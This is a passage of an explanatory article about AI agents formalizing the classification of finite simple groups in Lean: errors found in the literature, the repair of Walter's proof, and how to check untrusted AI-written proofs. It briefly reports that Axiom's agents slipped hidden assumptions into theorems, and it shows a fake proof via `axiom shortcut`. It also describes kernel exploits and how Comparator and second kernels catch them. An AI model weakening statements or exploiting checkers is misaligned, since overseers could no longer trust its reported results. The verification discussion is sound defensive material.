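Sometimes the lemma is true and only its printed proof is wrong. In a paper by Graham Higman, for example, a basis listed as u₀, …, uₘ should stop at uₘ₋₁. The Tsinghua agents corrected this without help. Their system recorded such repairs only in its logs, so Nie and colleagues had to look for them afterwards and may have missed some. A new project should record each repair when an agent makes it, with the printed statement, the evidence that it is wrong, the correction and the later results that depend on it.

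### How sound was the literature?

There is good evidence that the literature was sound in substance. The published list of simple groups was complete, and the team resolved all 34 deviations during the 24-day project. The original proof was 15,000 pages long, so it had about one noteworthy deviation per 440 pages. Even if each deviation was in a different article, they affected fewer than 7% of the roughly 500 articles.

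But referees, editors and later readers had also let false statements stand for decades. The lemma on quasithin groups had been in print for 22 years, and the faulty argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem for 40. Such errors are not limited to group theory. Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen papers in his own areas of interest. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. Some were stated theorems that had counterexamples. The sample is small and he chose the papers himself. He adds that such mistakes rarely lead to a public correction.

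The literature probably contains more serious faults than the 34 counted. The agents had to examine only the results that their proof needed, and the initial blueprint drew on 139 works. If the deviations were all in different works, they would affect about a quarter of the 139. An agent can also prove a true lemma in its own way and never notice that the printed proof is wrong. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that, in autoformalization generally, a Lean proof of a theorem does not show that the written argument it came from was correct. Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can blow up, where they found that the Lean proof and the written proof do not correspond.

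The counts therefore give more reason to trust the classification than to trust any particular lemma from its literature. Most of the faults were repairable because the authors understood the groups they were writing about, even where they had misstated a fact about them. Many people had also approached the classification from different directions, whereas a technical lemma from one of the articles might never have been tested on a group of 120 elements.

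## The Unbalanced Group Theorem and its new proof

The most substantial of the 34 deviations concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which controls the cores of involution centralizers. Cook points out that the research paper accompanying Axiom's formalization is about this theorem, not the classification as a whole.

A finite group G is unbalanced if it has an involution t for which the core O(G) does not contain O(C_G(t)), and balanced otherwise. A non-abelian simple group has a trivial core, so it is balanced exactly when all its involution centralizers have trivial cores.

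For example, t = (1 2)(3 4) is an involution in A₇. A permutation that commutes with t can permute the points 1 to 4 in eight ways and the points 5 to 7 in six. Half of the 48 combinations are even, so the centralizer of t in A₇ has 24 elements. The subgroup generated by (5 6 7) is normal in the centralizer and has order 3, the largest odd divisor of 24, so it is the centralizer's core. O(A₇) is trivial, so A₇ is unbalanced. In A₅, the centralizer of every involution is a Klein four-group, which has no non-trivial subgroup of odd order, so A₅ is balanced.

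S₅ contains A₅ as a normal subgroup of index two. It is unbalanced because (3 4 5) generates the core of the centralizer of the involution (1 2).

In PSL₂(q) with q odd, the centralizer of an involution is dihedral of order q − 1 or q + 1, whichever is divisible by four. Its core consists of the rotations of odd order.

| Group | Order of C_G(t) | Order of its core | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₅ | 4 | 1 | balanced |
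| S₅, t = (1 2) | 12 | 3 | unbalanced |
| A₇ | 24 | 3 | unbalanced |
| PSL₂(7) | 8 | 1 | balanced |
| PSL₂(11) | 12 | 3 | unbalanced |
| PSL₂(49) | 48 | 3 | unbalanced |

### What the theorem says about unbalanced groups

The theorem describes an unbalanced group in terms of its 2-components. A 2-component J is defined like a component, except that only J/O(J) has to be quasisimple. J itself must still have no non-trivial abelian quotient. The quotient of J/O(J) by its centre is a simple group, called the simple quotient of J.

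Gilman and Solomon (1979), in *Finite Groups with Small Unbalancing 2-Components*, give the statement, which was then still a conjecture. Suppose that O(G) does not contain O(C_G(t)) for some involution t. Then G has a 2-component L such that conjugation by elements of O(C_G(t)) acts non-trivially on the simple quotient of L, and this simple quotient is one of the following:

- a group of Lie type over a field of odd size
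- an alternating group of odd degree
- PSL₃(4)
- He, the sporadic group named after Dieter Held

In the examples above, L is A₇ for the group A₇ and A₅ for the group S₅. If an involution in Sₙ fixes f points, its centralizer contains all permutations of those points, and the core of the centralizer is non-trivial only when f = 3. An involution moves an even number of points, so the degree n must be odd.

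PSL₃(4) is on the list because of an involution outside the group. Involution centralizers within PSL₃(4) have order 64, so their cores are trivial. But PSL₃(4) has an automorphism of order two that inverts and transposes a matrix and squares its entries. The elements this automorphism fixes form a group of order 72 with a core of order nine. Adding the automorphism to PSL₃(4) therefore gives an unbalanced group. The same happens with He and one of its outer automorphisms.

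### The B-conjecture

Thompson formulated the B-conjecture in 1973, inspired by Aschbacher's work on standard components. Gorenstein and Walter had already verified it in many cases without stating a general conjecture. It says that

[L(H), O(H)] ⊆ O(G)

for every 2-local subgroup H of a finite group G. Here L(H) is the product of the 2-components of H, and the brackets stand for the subgroup generated by all xyx⁻¹y⁻¹ with x in L(H) and y in O(H). If G is simple, O(G) is trivial, so the 2-components of H must commute with its core. It follows that they are quasisimple, which makes them components of H.

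For an example of what this rules out, take all lists of five numbers modulo 3 whose sum is 0. These 81 lists form a group under addition. A₅ permutes the five places, and combining the two groups gives a group J with 81 · 60 = 4,860 elements. J has no non-trivial abelian quotient, and dividing it by its core, the 81 lists, leaves A₅. But J is not quasisimple and has no components. If J were a normal subgroup of an involution centralizer, the centralizer modulo its core would have a component A₅ that does not come from a component of the centralizer itself. The classification next needs Aschbacher's component theorem, which would then have no component to apply to.

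A non-trivial core does not by itself violate the B-conjecture. The centralizer of an involution in A₇ has a core of order three, but it satisfies the conjecture because it has no 2-components.

The Unbalanced Group Theorem quickly removes the problem from the classification. Let G be a minimal counterexample to the classification, and suppose G is unbalanced. Since G is simple, its only 2-component is G itself, so by the theorem G is one of the four kinds of group above. All of these are on the classification's list, which contradicts the choice of G. Hence G is balanced, its involution centralizers have trivial cores, and their 2-components are components.

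The B-conjecture also covers groups that are not simple and 2-local subgroups that are not involution centralizers. For these, Gilman and Solomon need one more tool, a theorem of Gorenstein and Walter called L-balance. If a group A whose order is a power of 2 acts on a group N, and C_N(A) consists of the elements that A fixes, then

L(C_N(A)) ⊆ L(N).

In other words, the 2-components of the smaller group lie in the product of the 2-components of N. Gilman and Solomon say that the full B-conjecture follows by a short argument from L-balance and the properties of the simple groups in the theorem.

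### Proving the theorem by induction

The Unbalanced Group Theorem implies the B-conjecture, but its generality makes it easier to prove by induction. Conversations among Aschbacher, David Goldschmidt, Thompson and Walter in 1974 drew attention to it partly for this reason.

The induction begins where the signalizer functor method fails, with cores that do not satisfy the compatibility condition

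O(C_G(x)) ∩ C_G(a) ⊆ O(C_G(a)) for all commuting involutions a and x.

A₁₁ shows how the condition can fail. Let

a = (1 2)(3 4) and x = (1 2)(3 4)(5 6)(7 8).

The core of C_G(x) consists of the powers of (9 10 11), which also commute with a. But C_G(a) contains all even permutations of the points 5 to 11, a copy of A₇, and the core of C_G(a) is trivial. So (9 10 11) is in the left-hand side but not the right-hand side.

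Suppose the condition fails in an unknown group G. The left-hand side is a normal subgroup of odd order in the centralizer of x within C_G(a). Since it does not lie in O(C_G(a)), the group C_G(a) is unbalanced. It is also smaller than G, so by induction it satisfies the theorem and has a 2-component J whose simple quotient is known, and on which both x and part of the core of C_G(x) act non-trivially. In A₁₁, J is the copy of A₇.

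The remaining step is to find every group G that can contain such a J. Aschbacher and Solomon had done this for alternating J of degree nine or more, and several other mathematicians had done it for most J of Lie type. The hardest cases were the smallest, where J has the simple quotient PSL₂(q), A₇ or PSL₃(4), because small groups occur inside many larger ones. Gilman and Solomon quote a theorem of Richard Foote and Morton Harris that lists the possibilities for G when J is maximal and has quotient PSL₂(q) or A₇. The list has 27 entries, several of them sporadic groups.

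A 2-component is maximal if no sequence of moves between centralizers of commuting involutions changes its simple quotient. For example, in A₁₃, the centralizer of (1 2)(3 4)(5 6)(7 8) has a component A₅, which acts on the points 9 to 13. This A₅ commutes with (1 2)(3 4), whose centralizer has a component A₉ on the points 5 to 13. Moving from the first involution to the second enlarges the component from A₅ to A₉, so this A₅ is not maximal. In general, for commuting involutions a and b, a move goes from a 2-component of C_G(a) on which b acts trivially (at least modulo its core) to a corresponding 2-component of C_G(b). Solomon developed the theory of maximal 2-components in 1976.

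Gilman and Solomon's main theorem handles the small cases by choosing a, x and J so that J is as large as possible in a suitable sense. There are then three possible outcomes: G satisfies the Unbalanced Group Theorem, some involution centralizer has a 2-component with quotient PSL₂(r²) for an odd prime power r, or moving from J to any other involution of the kind just described leaves the simple quotient unchanged. In the third case, J is maximal and the list of Foote and Harris applies.

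They completed the proof assuming that two sets of standard component problems would be solved, one concerning PSL₃(4) and the other concerning six groups of Lie type with q = 3. The conjecture was already coming to be treated as a theorem. *Standard Components of Type M12 and 3* (Finkelstein and Solomon, 1979) calls the Unbalanced Group Theorem the main contribution to identifying a group from a component of a centralizer.

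### The false step in Walter's proof

Axiom based its formalization on a later proof, which John Walter published in 1986, presumably in his American Mathematical Society memoir on the B-conjecture. A single long work must have looked easier to translate than the older proof, which is spread across papers by about ten people. One result that Gilman and Solomon cite comes from a German doctoral dissertation.

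According to 机器之心, Walter defined a family of groups and assumed that a certain operation on them always leads to simple groups in the same family. The agents found that this fails for PSL₂(49).

The calculation is short. The field with 49 elements consists of the numbers u + vi, where u and v are integers modulo 7 and i² = −1. It has one automorphism of order two, σ, which sends i to −i. Applying σ to every entry of a matrix gives an automorphism of PSL₂(49), also of order two. To find the elements that σ fixes, recall that two matrices count as the same if one is a multiple of the other. There are two possibilities:

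- matrices of determinant 1 with entries modulo 7, which give the 168 elements of PSL₂(7)
- matrices iB, where B has entries modulo 7 and determinant −1, which give another 168 elements

Each matrix iB has determinant i² · (−1) = 1, so it represents an element of PSL₂(49), and σ fixes that element because it sends iB to −iB, which represents the same element. The fixed elements therefore form a group of order 336. PSL₂(7) is a normal subgroup of index two in this group and is its only component.

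Walter's family contained PSL₂(49) but not PSL₂(7). 虎嗅网 explains that the family excluded PSL₂(7) because 7 is a Mersenne prime, a prime one less than a power of 2. It makes sense to treat such primes separately because PSL₂(p) is balanced when p is a Mersenne prime greater than 3. Its involution centralizers have p + 1 elements, which is a power of 2, so their cores are trivial. PSL₂(p²) is unbalanced, however, as the table shows for p = 7.

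The same calculation works for p = 31, where σ leads from PSL₂(961) to PSL₂(31). If Walter's definition treats 31 the same way as 7, this is another counterexample, and every larger Mersenne prime gives one too.

The operation arises in a proof by induction when one moves between centralizers. Suppose C_G(b) has a component PSL₂(49), and an involution a commuting with b acts on this component as σ does. Then, by L-balance, the product of the 2-components of C_G(a) contains PSL₂(7). An argument that assumes every simple group arising this way is in the family does not cover this case.

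The counterexample does not contradict the Unbalanced Group Theorem, because PSL₂(7) is a group of Lie type over a field of odd size and so is on the theorem's list. Specialists also knew the relationship between PSL₂(49) and PSL₂(7) well. The first entry in the list that Gilman and Solomon quote is PSL₂(q²) with a field automorphism and the component PSL₂(q), and this entry was in print seven years before Walter's proof. Their main theorem also has a separate outcome for PSL₂(r²). To see the mistake, someone had to compare this configuration with the exact definition of Walter's family. An agent that has to prove the closure claim in Lean makes this comparison for every group the definition allows.

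### Axiom's replacement argument

Axiom could not repair the proof just by adding PSL₂(7) to the family, because later steps might depend on its absence. After consulting Lyons and Solomon, the company based a new argument on Solomon's 1976 theory of maximal 2-components.

The new argument no longer requires that every simple group involved belong to Walter's family. Instead, according to Axiom Math's *Selected publications*, it tracks how the simple pieces of subgroups relate to one another. Solomon's theory provides this kind of information. The tracking takes work because the simple piece can differ between centralizers, as in the A₁₃ example, where it is A₅ in one and A₉ in another. A proof must determine when such a change can occur.

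The next step is the new result, Theorem 2.3 of the 35-page paper, titled "Preservation of simple tops". 机器之心 says it proves that, under the required conditions, the relevant simple structure survives when one compares particular subgroups. The "top" of a 2-component is presumably its simple quotient. The changes from A₅ to A₉ and from PSL₂(49) to PSL₂(7) show that the theorem cannot hold for every pair of subgroups, so the conditions are necessary. Gilman and Solomon's older main theorem reaches a similar conclusion in its last outcome, where the simple quotient stays the same from one centralizer to another.

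Finally, the argument combines Theorem 2.3 with previously known results to obtain the Unbalanced Group Theorem for simple groups. Axiom formalized this version in Lean. It is the version needed for the classification, because the minimal counterexample is simple.

People and agents both contributed to the new proof. 虎嗅网 reports that human mathematicians devised the route from Solomon's theory and that AxiomProver then proved the new theorem. 机器之心 likewise credits the agents with constructing and formalizing Theorem 2.3. Axiom Math emphasizes the people more, crediting its mathematicians with the alternative proof and its engineers with finding the counterexamples while formalizing Walter's argument. These accounts are compatible, since people directed the agents, but they don't suggest that an AI system found and repaired the fault alone.

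Theorem 2.3 also turned out to be unnecessary for the classification. After the formalization was finished, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter argument that reaches the same conclusion without the theorem, using the methods of the first-generation proof. Axiom still kept the theorem, which is a new result about finite groups, and its proof.

### Proofs that avoid the false step

虎嗅网 exaggerates when it writes that the fault put the whole 15,000-page proof at risk of collapse. Axiom Math itself says that other proofs of the Unbalanced Group Theorem remain valid and that the classification is unaffected. Gilman and Solomon's approach, for example, predates Walter's and does not rely on his closure claim. The false step was still a serious obstacle for the project, which had chosen to formalize Walter's proof.

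The second-generation proof does not depend on Walter's argument either. In his 1995 account, Solomon lists the background results that the series takes from elsewhere, and the Unbalanced Group Theorem is not among them. For large groups, the series uses signalizer functors to verify what it needs for many elements of some prime order p. This requires a version of the B-conjecture for those elements, but not a prior classification of all unbalanced groups. For smaller groups, where signalizer functors fail, the series uses different arguments that are long and delicate.

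Solomon also hoped for a shorter proof of the B-conjecture and its analogues for odd primes. He thought Brauer's theory of modular representations, which express group elements as matrices over fields of prime characteristic, might provide one and simplify the classification considerably. Axiom's argument is more traditional, since it extends a theory Solomon published fifty years earlier.

Lyons and Solomon helped with the repair, but as of early December 2026, neither they nor any other group theorist outside Axiom seems to have published an assessment of it. Such assessments aren't needed to establish that the formalized proof is correct, but they would help in judging whether Theorem 2.3 has applications beyond this proof and whether the shorter argument that Axiom found afterwards should replace Walter's in the literature.

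## Checking the finished code

Once people have settled the statement, an examiner still has to check that the code compiles, proves that statement, and does not exploit a bug in Lean's kernel. In his post on Xena, Buzzard asks these questions about any Lean project, particularly if AI wrote it.

How strict the checks should be depends on who wrote the code. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of Lean's official manual, the Lean Language Reference, calls a proof honest if its author was trying to write a valid one, even if it contains mistakes. It calls a proof malicious if the code goes out of its way to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and this category includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs. Nobody can have reviewed the formalization's 43.1 million lines in a few weeks, so it needs the strictest checks, whatever one thinks of Axiom.

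### Compiling in isolation

The command `lake build` compiles a Lean project. For each file, Lean works out the full proofs behind the commands, passes them to the kernel and stores the result in a compiled file. Compiling a file also runs any metaprograms in it, which are programs that write proofs or extend the language. In principle, a metaprogram can do anything on the computer that the user can, including deleting files. Buzzard therefore compiled Anthropic's Fermat code in a sandbox, which limits what a program can access.

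The examiner also needs the versions of Lean, Mathlib and Tau Ceti that the project specifies. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a test of 26 small Lean files under six Lean releases. Two stopped compiling under newer releases, although their mathematics was fine.

A failed build normally ends with an error message that gives the file and line. Running out of memory also stops a build, but it shows nothing about the proof. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to build the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the build worked.

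A successful build rules out ordinary failures, such as a proof with a missing case. It does not rule out this:

```lean
import Mathlib

axiom shortcut {P : Prop} : P

theorem odd_order {G : Type*} [Group G] [Finite G]
    (_ : Odd (Nat.card G)) : IsSolvable G := shortcut

#print axioms odd_order
```

Under the axiom `shortcut`, every statement is true, and the theorem's proof uses it in place of Feit and Thompson's 255-page argument. Lean compiles the file without errors or warnings, and someone who read only the theorem's statement would find nothing wrong with it.

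The check marks that Lean's editor shows next to a finished theorem are not conclusive either. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) presents a bogus proof that got them in Lean 4.33.1. The bug was in a function that cuts up strings, not in the kernel, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

### Axioms and placeholders

The last line of the example exposes the trick. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, and here the list includes `shortcut`. An ordinary theorem depends on at most three standard axioms:

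- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` makes elements equal in a quotient if the quotient is supposed to treat them as the same. In a quotient group G/N, for example, it makes the classes of two elements equal if they differ only by an element of N.
- `Classical.choice` provides an element of any type that is known to have one. Together with the other two axioms, it implies that every statement is either true or false, which mathematicians assume whenever they argue by contradiction.

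If a proof depends on the placeholder `sorry`, the list also includes it, under the name `sorryAx`. Checking the list is the most reliable way to find unfinished proofs in a large project. Lean prints a warning for a theorem whose own proof contains `sorry`, but theorems that rely on it can still get check marks, and one warning is easy to miss among thousands of files. If `sorryAx` is absent from the list for the final theorem, no part of its proof is a placeholder, even if other theorems in the repository are unfinished.

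Another possible entry comes from native evaluation, in which a compiled program does a calculation and the kernel accepts the answer without checking it. This is tempting for the sporadic groups, which involve long calculations. In Lean versions up to 4.28.0, such a proof depends on the axiom `Lean.trustCompiler`. According to the Lean Language Reference, external checkers cannot check these proofs because they lack access to Lean's compiler.

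The examiner should list the axioms used by the final theorem itself. Lean's newer command `lake check` also lists axioms, but for the whole project and Lean's own basic library. Artificial Wasteland reports that it named all three standard axioms for a project whose only theorem uses none. A theorem's list can also change when its proof does not. One small theorem gained `Classical.choice` between Lean 4.35.0 and 4.36.0 because the newer release automatically chose a different proof of a fact that the theorem needed. Such a change would be harmless for the classification, which should depend on all three axioms anyway.

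The list of axioms does not include the hidden assumptions that Axiom's agents added to some of their theorems, because an extra hypothesis is not an axiom. Such an assumption matters to the examiner only in the final theorem, where it would be part of the statement.

### Replaying the proofs

The build and the axiom list both rely on the Lean session that ran the code. A metaprogram can interfere with that session, for instance by adding a theorem without sending its proof to the kernel. The tool `leanchecker` (formerly `lean4checker`) catches this by reading the compiled files and sending the proofs in them to the kernel again. It stops with an error if the kernel rejects one.

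Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* compares these checks on tiny files that all build successfully. Five of the files appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and another that 1 is prime. The last column gives the result from nanoda, a separately written kernel.

| What is wrong with the file | Build | Axiom list | Replay | nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It adds 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom | passes | shows the axiom | passes | fails |
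| Its proof is `sorry` | passes with a warning | shows `sorryAx` | passes | fails |
| It switches off the kernel's check | passes | shows nothing | fails | fails |
| Its number system has only one number | passes | nothing unusual | passes | passes |
| It redefines the plus sign | passes | shows nothing | passes | passes |
| Its definition of "prime" omits n ≥ 2 | passes | nothing unusual | passes | passes |

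Nanoda rejected the added axiom and the `sorry` because Sonny had configured it to permit only the three standard axioms. No automatic check catches the one-number system, the new plus sign or the faulty definition of "prime", because the proofs in those files are valid. Only a person who reads the definitions will notice that the proofs establish something other than what they appear to.

Replay uses the same kernel as the build, so it repeats any mistake the kernel makes. `leanchecker` also assumes the compiled files have the correct format, so an attacker could forge one. To save time on a large project, the examiner can replay only some files and take a trusted library such as Mathlib as given.

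### Comparator

For code that might be malicious, the manual recommends Comparator, a tool from the Lean FRO. It combines the earlier checks with a comparison of statements. As Lean's *Comparator* explains, the examiner writes a Challenge file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` as its proof. The other side supplies a Solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator then works as follows:

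1. It builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results in a format that other programs can read.
2. It checks that the theorem's statement, and every definition the statement uses, is the same in both.
3. It checks that the Solution's proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It passes the exported proofs to the kernel outside the sandbox, where the Solution's own code no longer runs.

For the Feit–Thompson theorem, the Challenge could be `odd_order` with `sorry` as its proof. The version that uses `shortcut` would fail at step 3. A Solution that added a hypothesis or changed the meaning of `IsSolvable` would fail at step 2.

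The Challenge for the classification would contain the five-line statement and import Tau Ceti. Comparator assumes that the examiner controls or trusts everything the Challenge imports. So it can confirm that Axiom proved exactly the statement in Tau Ceti, but it cannot replace reading the definitions there.

Comparator's instructions also tell the examiner not to compile the Solution beforehand, because its code could alter the Challenge. In *Does anyone use Comparator?*, Rute (2025) asked other Lean users about their experience with the tool. One, who had used AI on Erdős problems, hesitated because he often compiled a solution many times while working on it for a long time. Rute replied that one can keep the Challenge somewhere safe and run the final check on a fresh machine. He thought Comparator would be the best checker available for Lean even if the user had compiled the Solution first.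 Another user got an "incompatible header" error on a valid one-line proof until he switched to another version of Lean. A failed run can therefore result from a problem with the installation, and the message usually shows which step went wrong.

Axiom similarly recommends that its own users check untrusted code with slower, isolated checkers. According to its documentation, Axiom's routine checking tool, *verify proof*, trusts the Lean environment so that it can handle many proofs, and a sufficiently creative adversary could therefore get an invalid proof past it.

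### The kernel bug of July 2026

All these checks depend on the kernel. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's code contained no `sorry` and the kernel accepted it, but the proof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to the way the kernel handled certain definitions.

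In Lean one can define a type by listing the ways to build its elements. The definition may use the new type inside another one, as in this definition of a tree:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

A tree is a node with a possibly empty list of smaller trees. To process such a nested definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type to replace `List Tree`. `List` has one parameter, the type of its entries, but other containers can have parameters that aren't used to build their elements. The auxiliary type omitted these parameters, so the kernel never checked that their values had the right type. A suitable ill-typed value could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Every other statement follows from `False`, so the kernel would have accepted a short file using this bug as a proof of the classification.

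Ordinary Lean code could not exploit the bug, because Lean checks those values before it sends a definition to the kernel. Only a metaprogram that sent the definition directly to the kernel could exploit it. De Moura rejects the suggestion that Lean should restrict metaprograms to prevent this. An attacker could bypass such a restriction by writing compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own.

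On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported it. An hour later, Lean's developers posted a fix that makes the kernel check the values it had skipped, and they released the corrected version the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026) lists a follow-up change that makes the kernel reject definitions that apply the type being defined to anything other than its own parameters. Such uses could previously go unnoticed in places that the kernel did not check.

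Comparator alone did not protect against the Collatz bug, according to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). It had protected against another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and the developers fixed six days earlier. Exploiting that bug required a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), and Comparator keeps the two apart. Isolation made no difference to the Collatz bug because the fault was in how the kernel treated the definition itself.

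### A second kernel

Buzzard's last question is whether the code exploits a bug in the official kernel. Checking the same proofs with an independently written kernel tests this, because an invalid proof would have to exploit a bug in each kernel to pass both checks.

Kumar's Collatz disproof passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda correctly checked the values that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug and did not verify a type name in one kind of expression. The disproof put an expression of this kind in the place that the official kernel never inspected. Nanoda's bug had already been fixed when Gopinathan made his report, so the current version would have rejected the proof. Another kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its code for these definitions is a port of the official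 code. An examiner should therefore use a second kernel with separately written code and make sure that both kernels are up to date.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, was unimpressed by independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on his blog Machine Logic, he wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Lean has to keep complete proofs to allow a second check, and these take up a lot of memory. Paulson compared this to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken when one needs it. In Isabelle, only the kernel can create theorems, and the system does not need to store their proofs.

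De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, gives some evidence on the other side. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel. The system found several, and nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's observation about past practice may still have been right, since these bugs came from a deliberate search and not from a proof that anyone had relied on. But this result shows that an independent kernel can detect the kind of error an examiner worries about.

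Lean now makes this check easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces the command `lake check --paranoid`, which exports a project and checks it with the official kernel and four others. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so it can never accept a proof of `False`. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner at the Lean FRO. The official kernel checked that proof, so the two kernels are not completely independent. Con-leche also relies on Lean's compiler, which could have bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

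If the kernels disagree, one of them has a bug or does not support some feature of the proof. Lean's Kernel Arena tests 36 kernels on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. In late November 2026, con-leche gave no wrong answers there but declined nine of the tests. When a kernel declines a proof, that is not evidence against the proof, but a rejection needs an explanation.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. Axiom's agents added hidden assumptions, but they did not need a bug to do so. An accidental exploit is also unlikely, since the known bugs require a metaprogram to send the kernel something that normal Lean code would never produce. A second kernel is still worth running, because nobody can rule out such a metaprogram by reading the code.

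### The logic behind the kernel

A kernel without bugs guarantees only that a proof follows the rules of Lean's logic. Hales traces these rules to the crisis that Bertrand Russell's paradox caused in 1901. Russell considered the set of all sets that are not elements of themselves, which leads to a contradiction whether or not it contains itself. Ernst Zermelo responded with axioms for set theory that do not allow such a set. Russell's solution was type theory, in which stating the paradox is a syntax error. Lean uses a modern version of type theory called the calculus of inductive constructions.

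To reassure mathematicians who are used to set theory, Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that encodes ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, in the calculus of inductive constructions. The paper also encodes a version of that calculus in ZFC with added inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist.

In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that a statement of second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. The classification can be put in this form because the multiplication table of a finite group can be coded as a whole number. A Lean proof of the classification therefore guarantees that a proof exists in this extension of set theory, which few mathematicians suspect of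 being inconsistent. The result concerns Lean's logic, not bugs in the kernel.

### Checking 43.1 million lines

Cureton and colleagues state that Lean's kernel checked every logical step of the classification proof. Outside confirmation is harder to find than for Anthropic's Fermat proof, where Buzzard's build provided an outside check of the compilation. Anthropic also checked the Fermat proof with Comparator and nanoda and found that it uses only the three standard axioms. The classification code is public, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the kernel check.

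Buzzard's machine for building the Fermat proof had 500 gigabytes of memory. The classification has 3.3 times as many lines, so it would need about 1.6 terabytes if memory grew in proportion. This estimate may be too high, because the Fermat build may not have used all the memory available. A smaller machine might also manage the job, more slowly, by compiling fewer files at once.

Replay should be much cheaper than compilation, because the kernel doesn't have to work out the proofs again. The Kernel Arena's figures for Mathlib, which has 2.5 million lines, give a rough idea of the cost if time and memory grow in proportion to the number of lines:

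| Kernel | Time for Mathlib | Memory for Mathlib | Estimated time for the classification | Estimated memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 34 minutes | 9.9 GB | 10 hours | 170 GB |
| nanoda | 16 minutes | 5.9 GB | 5 hours | 100 GB |
| con-leche | 17 minutes | 4.9 GB | 5 hours | 85 GB |

These are processor times, so a kernel that uses several cores would finish sooner. With eight threads, con-leche checks Mathlib in about 100 seconds. At that rate, the classification would take half an hour. These estimates could be off by a large factor, since a line written by an agent may take more or less work to check than a line of Mathlib.

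The size of the exported file may be a bigger obstacle than the checking time. Mathlib's export is 5.9 gigabytes, so the classification's could be around 100 gigabytes. De Moura wrote in October that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to the largest new projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. The Lean FRO is working on a more compact export format and on incremental checking, which would avoid repeating the whole check after every change. Until these are ready, checking the classification with a second kernel will probably require some engineering work as well as a large machine.

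An examiner who cannot compile the code could start from files someone else has compiled. Comparator allows this and does not rebuild a Solution if the compiled files are already there. It still exports the proofs and passes them to the kernel, so a successful check would show that the theorem is proved, but not that the published source code produces that proof, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse or change the code.

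## Using the result in later mathematics

Group theorists were using the classification long before a computer checked it. To prove a claim about all finite groups, they typically show that a smallest counterexample would be simple, or close to simple, and then rule out every group on the classification's list. Proofs from the Blog's *Finite Simple Groups* surveys the consequences and describes most of the proofs as intricate, technical and heavily dependent on case-by-case analysis. Some results need only part of the classification, often just the Feit–Thompson theorem.

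Some of the best-known uses of simple groups don't need the classification. In its announcement, Axiom mentions Edward Witten's 2007 proposal that a quantum theory with the Monster as a symmetry group could describe gravity in a simplified universe. That proposal depends on the Monster existing, but not on there being only 26 sporadic groups.

### Two elements generate every finite simple group

Two elements generate a group if every element of the group is a product of copies of them and their inverses. Every finite simple group has such a pair, and the proof checks this case by case for the groups listed in the classification.

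A cyclic group of prime order needs only one generator. For the alternating group Aₙ, take the 3-cycle (1 2 3) and a long cycle c:

c = (1 2 3 … n) if n is odd, and c = (2 3 … n) if n is even.

Both versions of c have odd length, so they are even permutations and lie in Aₙ. Repeatedly conjugating (1 2 3) by c gives (2 3 4), (3 4 5) and so on when n is odd, and (1 3 4), (1 4 5) and so on when n is even. In both cases these 3-cycles generate Aₙ.

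For groups of Lie type, the easiest example is PSL₂(p) with p prime. Let x be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and y the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying a matrix by powers of x and y adds multiples of one row to the other. These row operations reduce any 2 × 2 matrix of determinant 1 to the identity, so x and y generate the group. Over a field with q = pᶠ elements, the powers of x give only p of the q possible multiples, so one has to choose the pair more carefully. Robert Steinberg found suitable pairs for the groups of Lie type in 1962.

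That leaves the 26 sporadic groups, which have to be checked one by one. The check for M₁₁ is already done, because the group is defined by two permutations. Michael Aschbacher and Robert Guralnick completed this part in 1984.

Each of these steps concerns a known group. The classification is needed to prove the theorem for every finite simple group, because without it there might be an undiscovered one that needs three generators.

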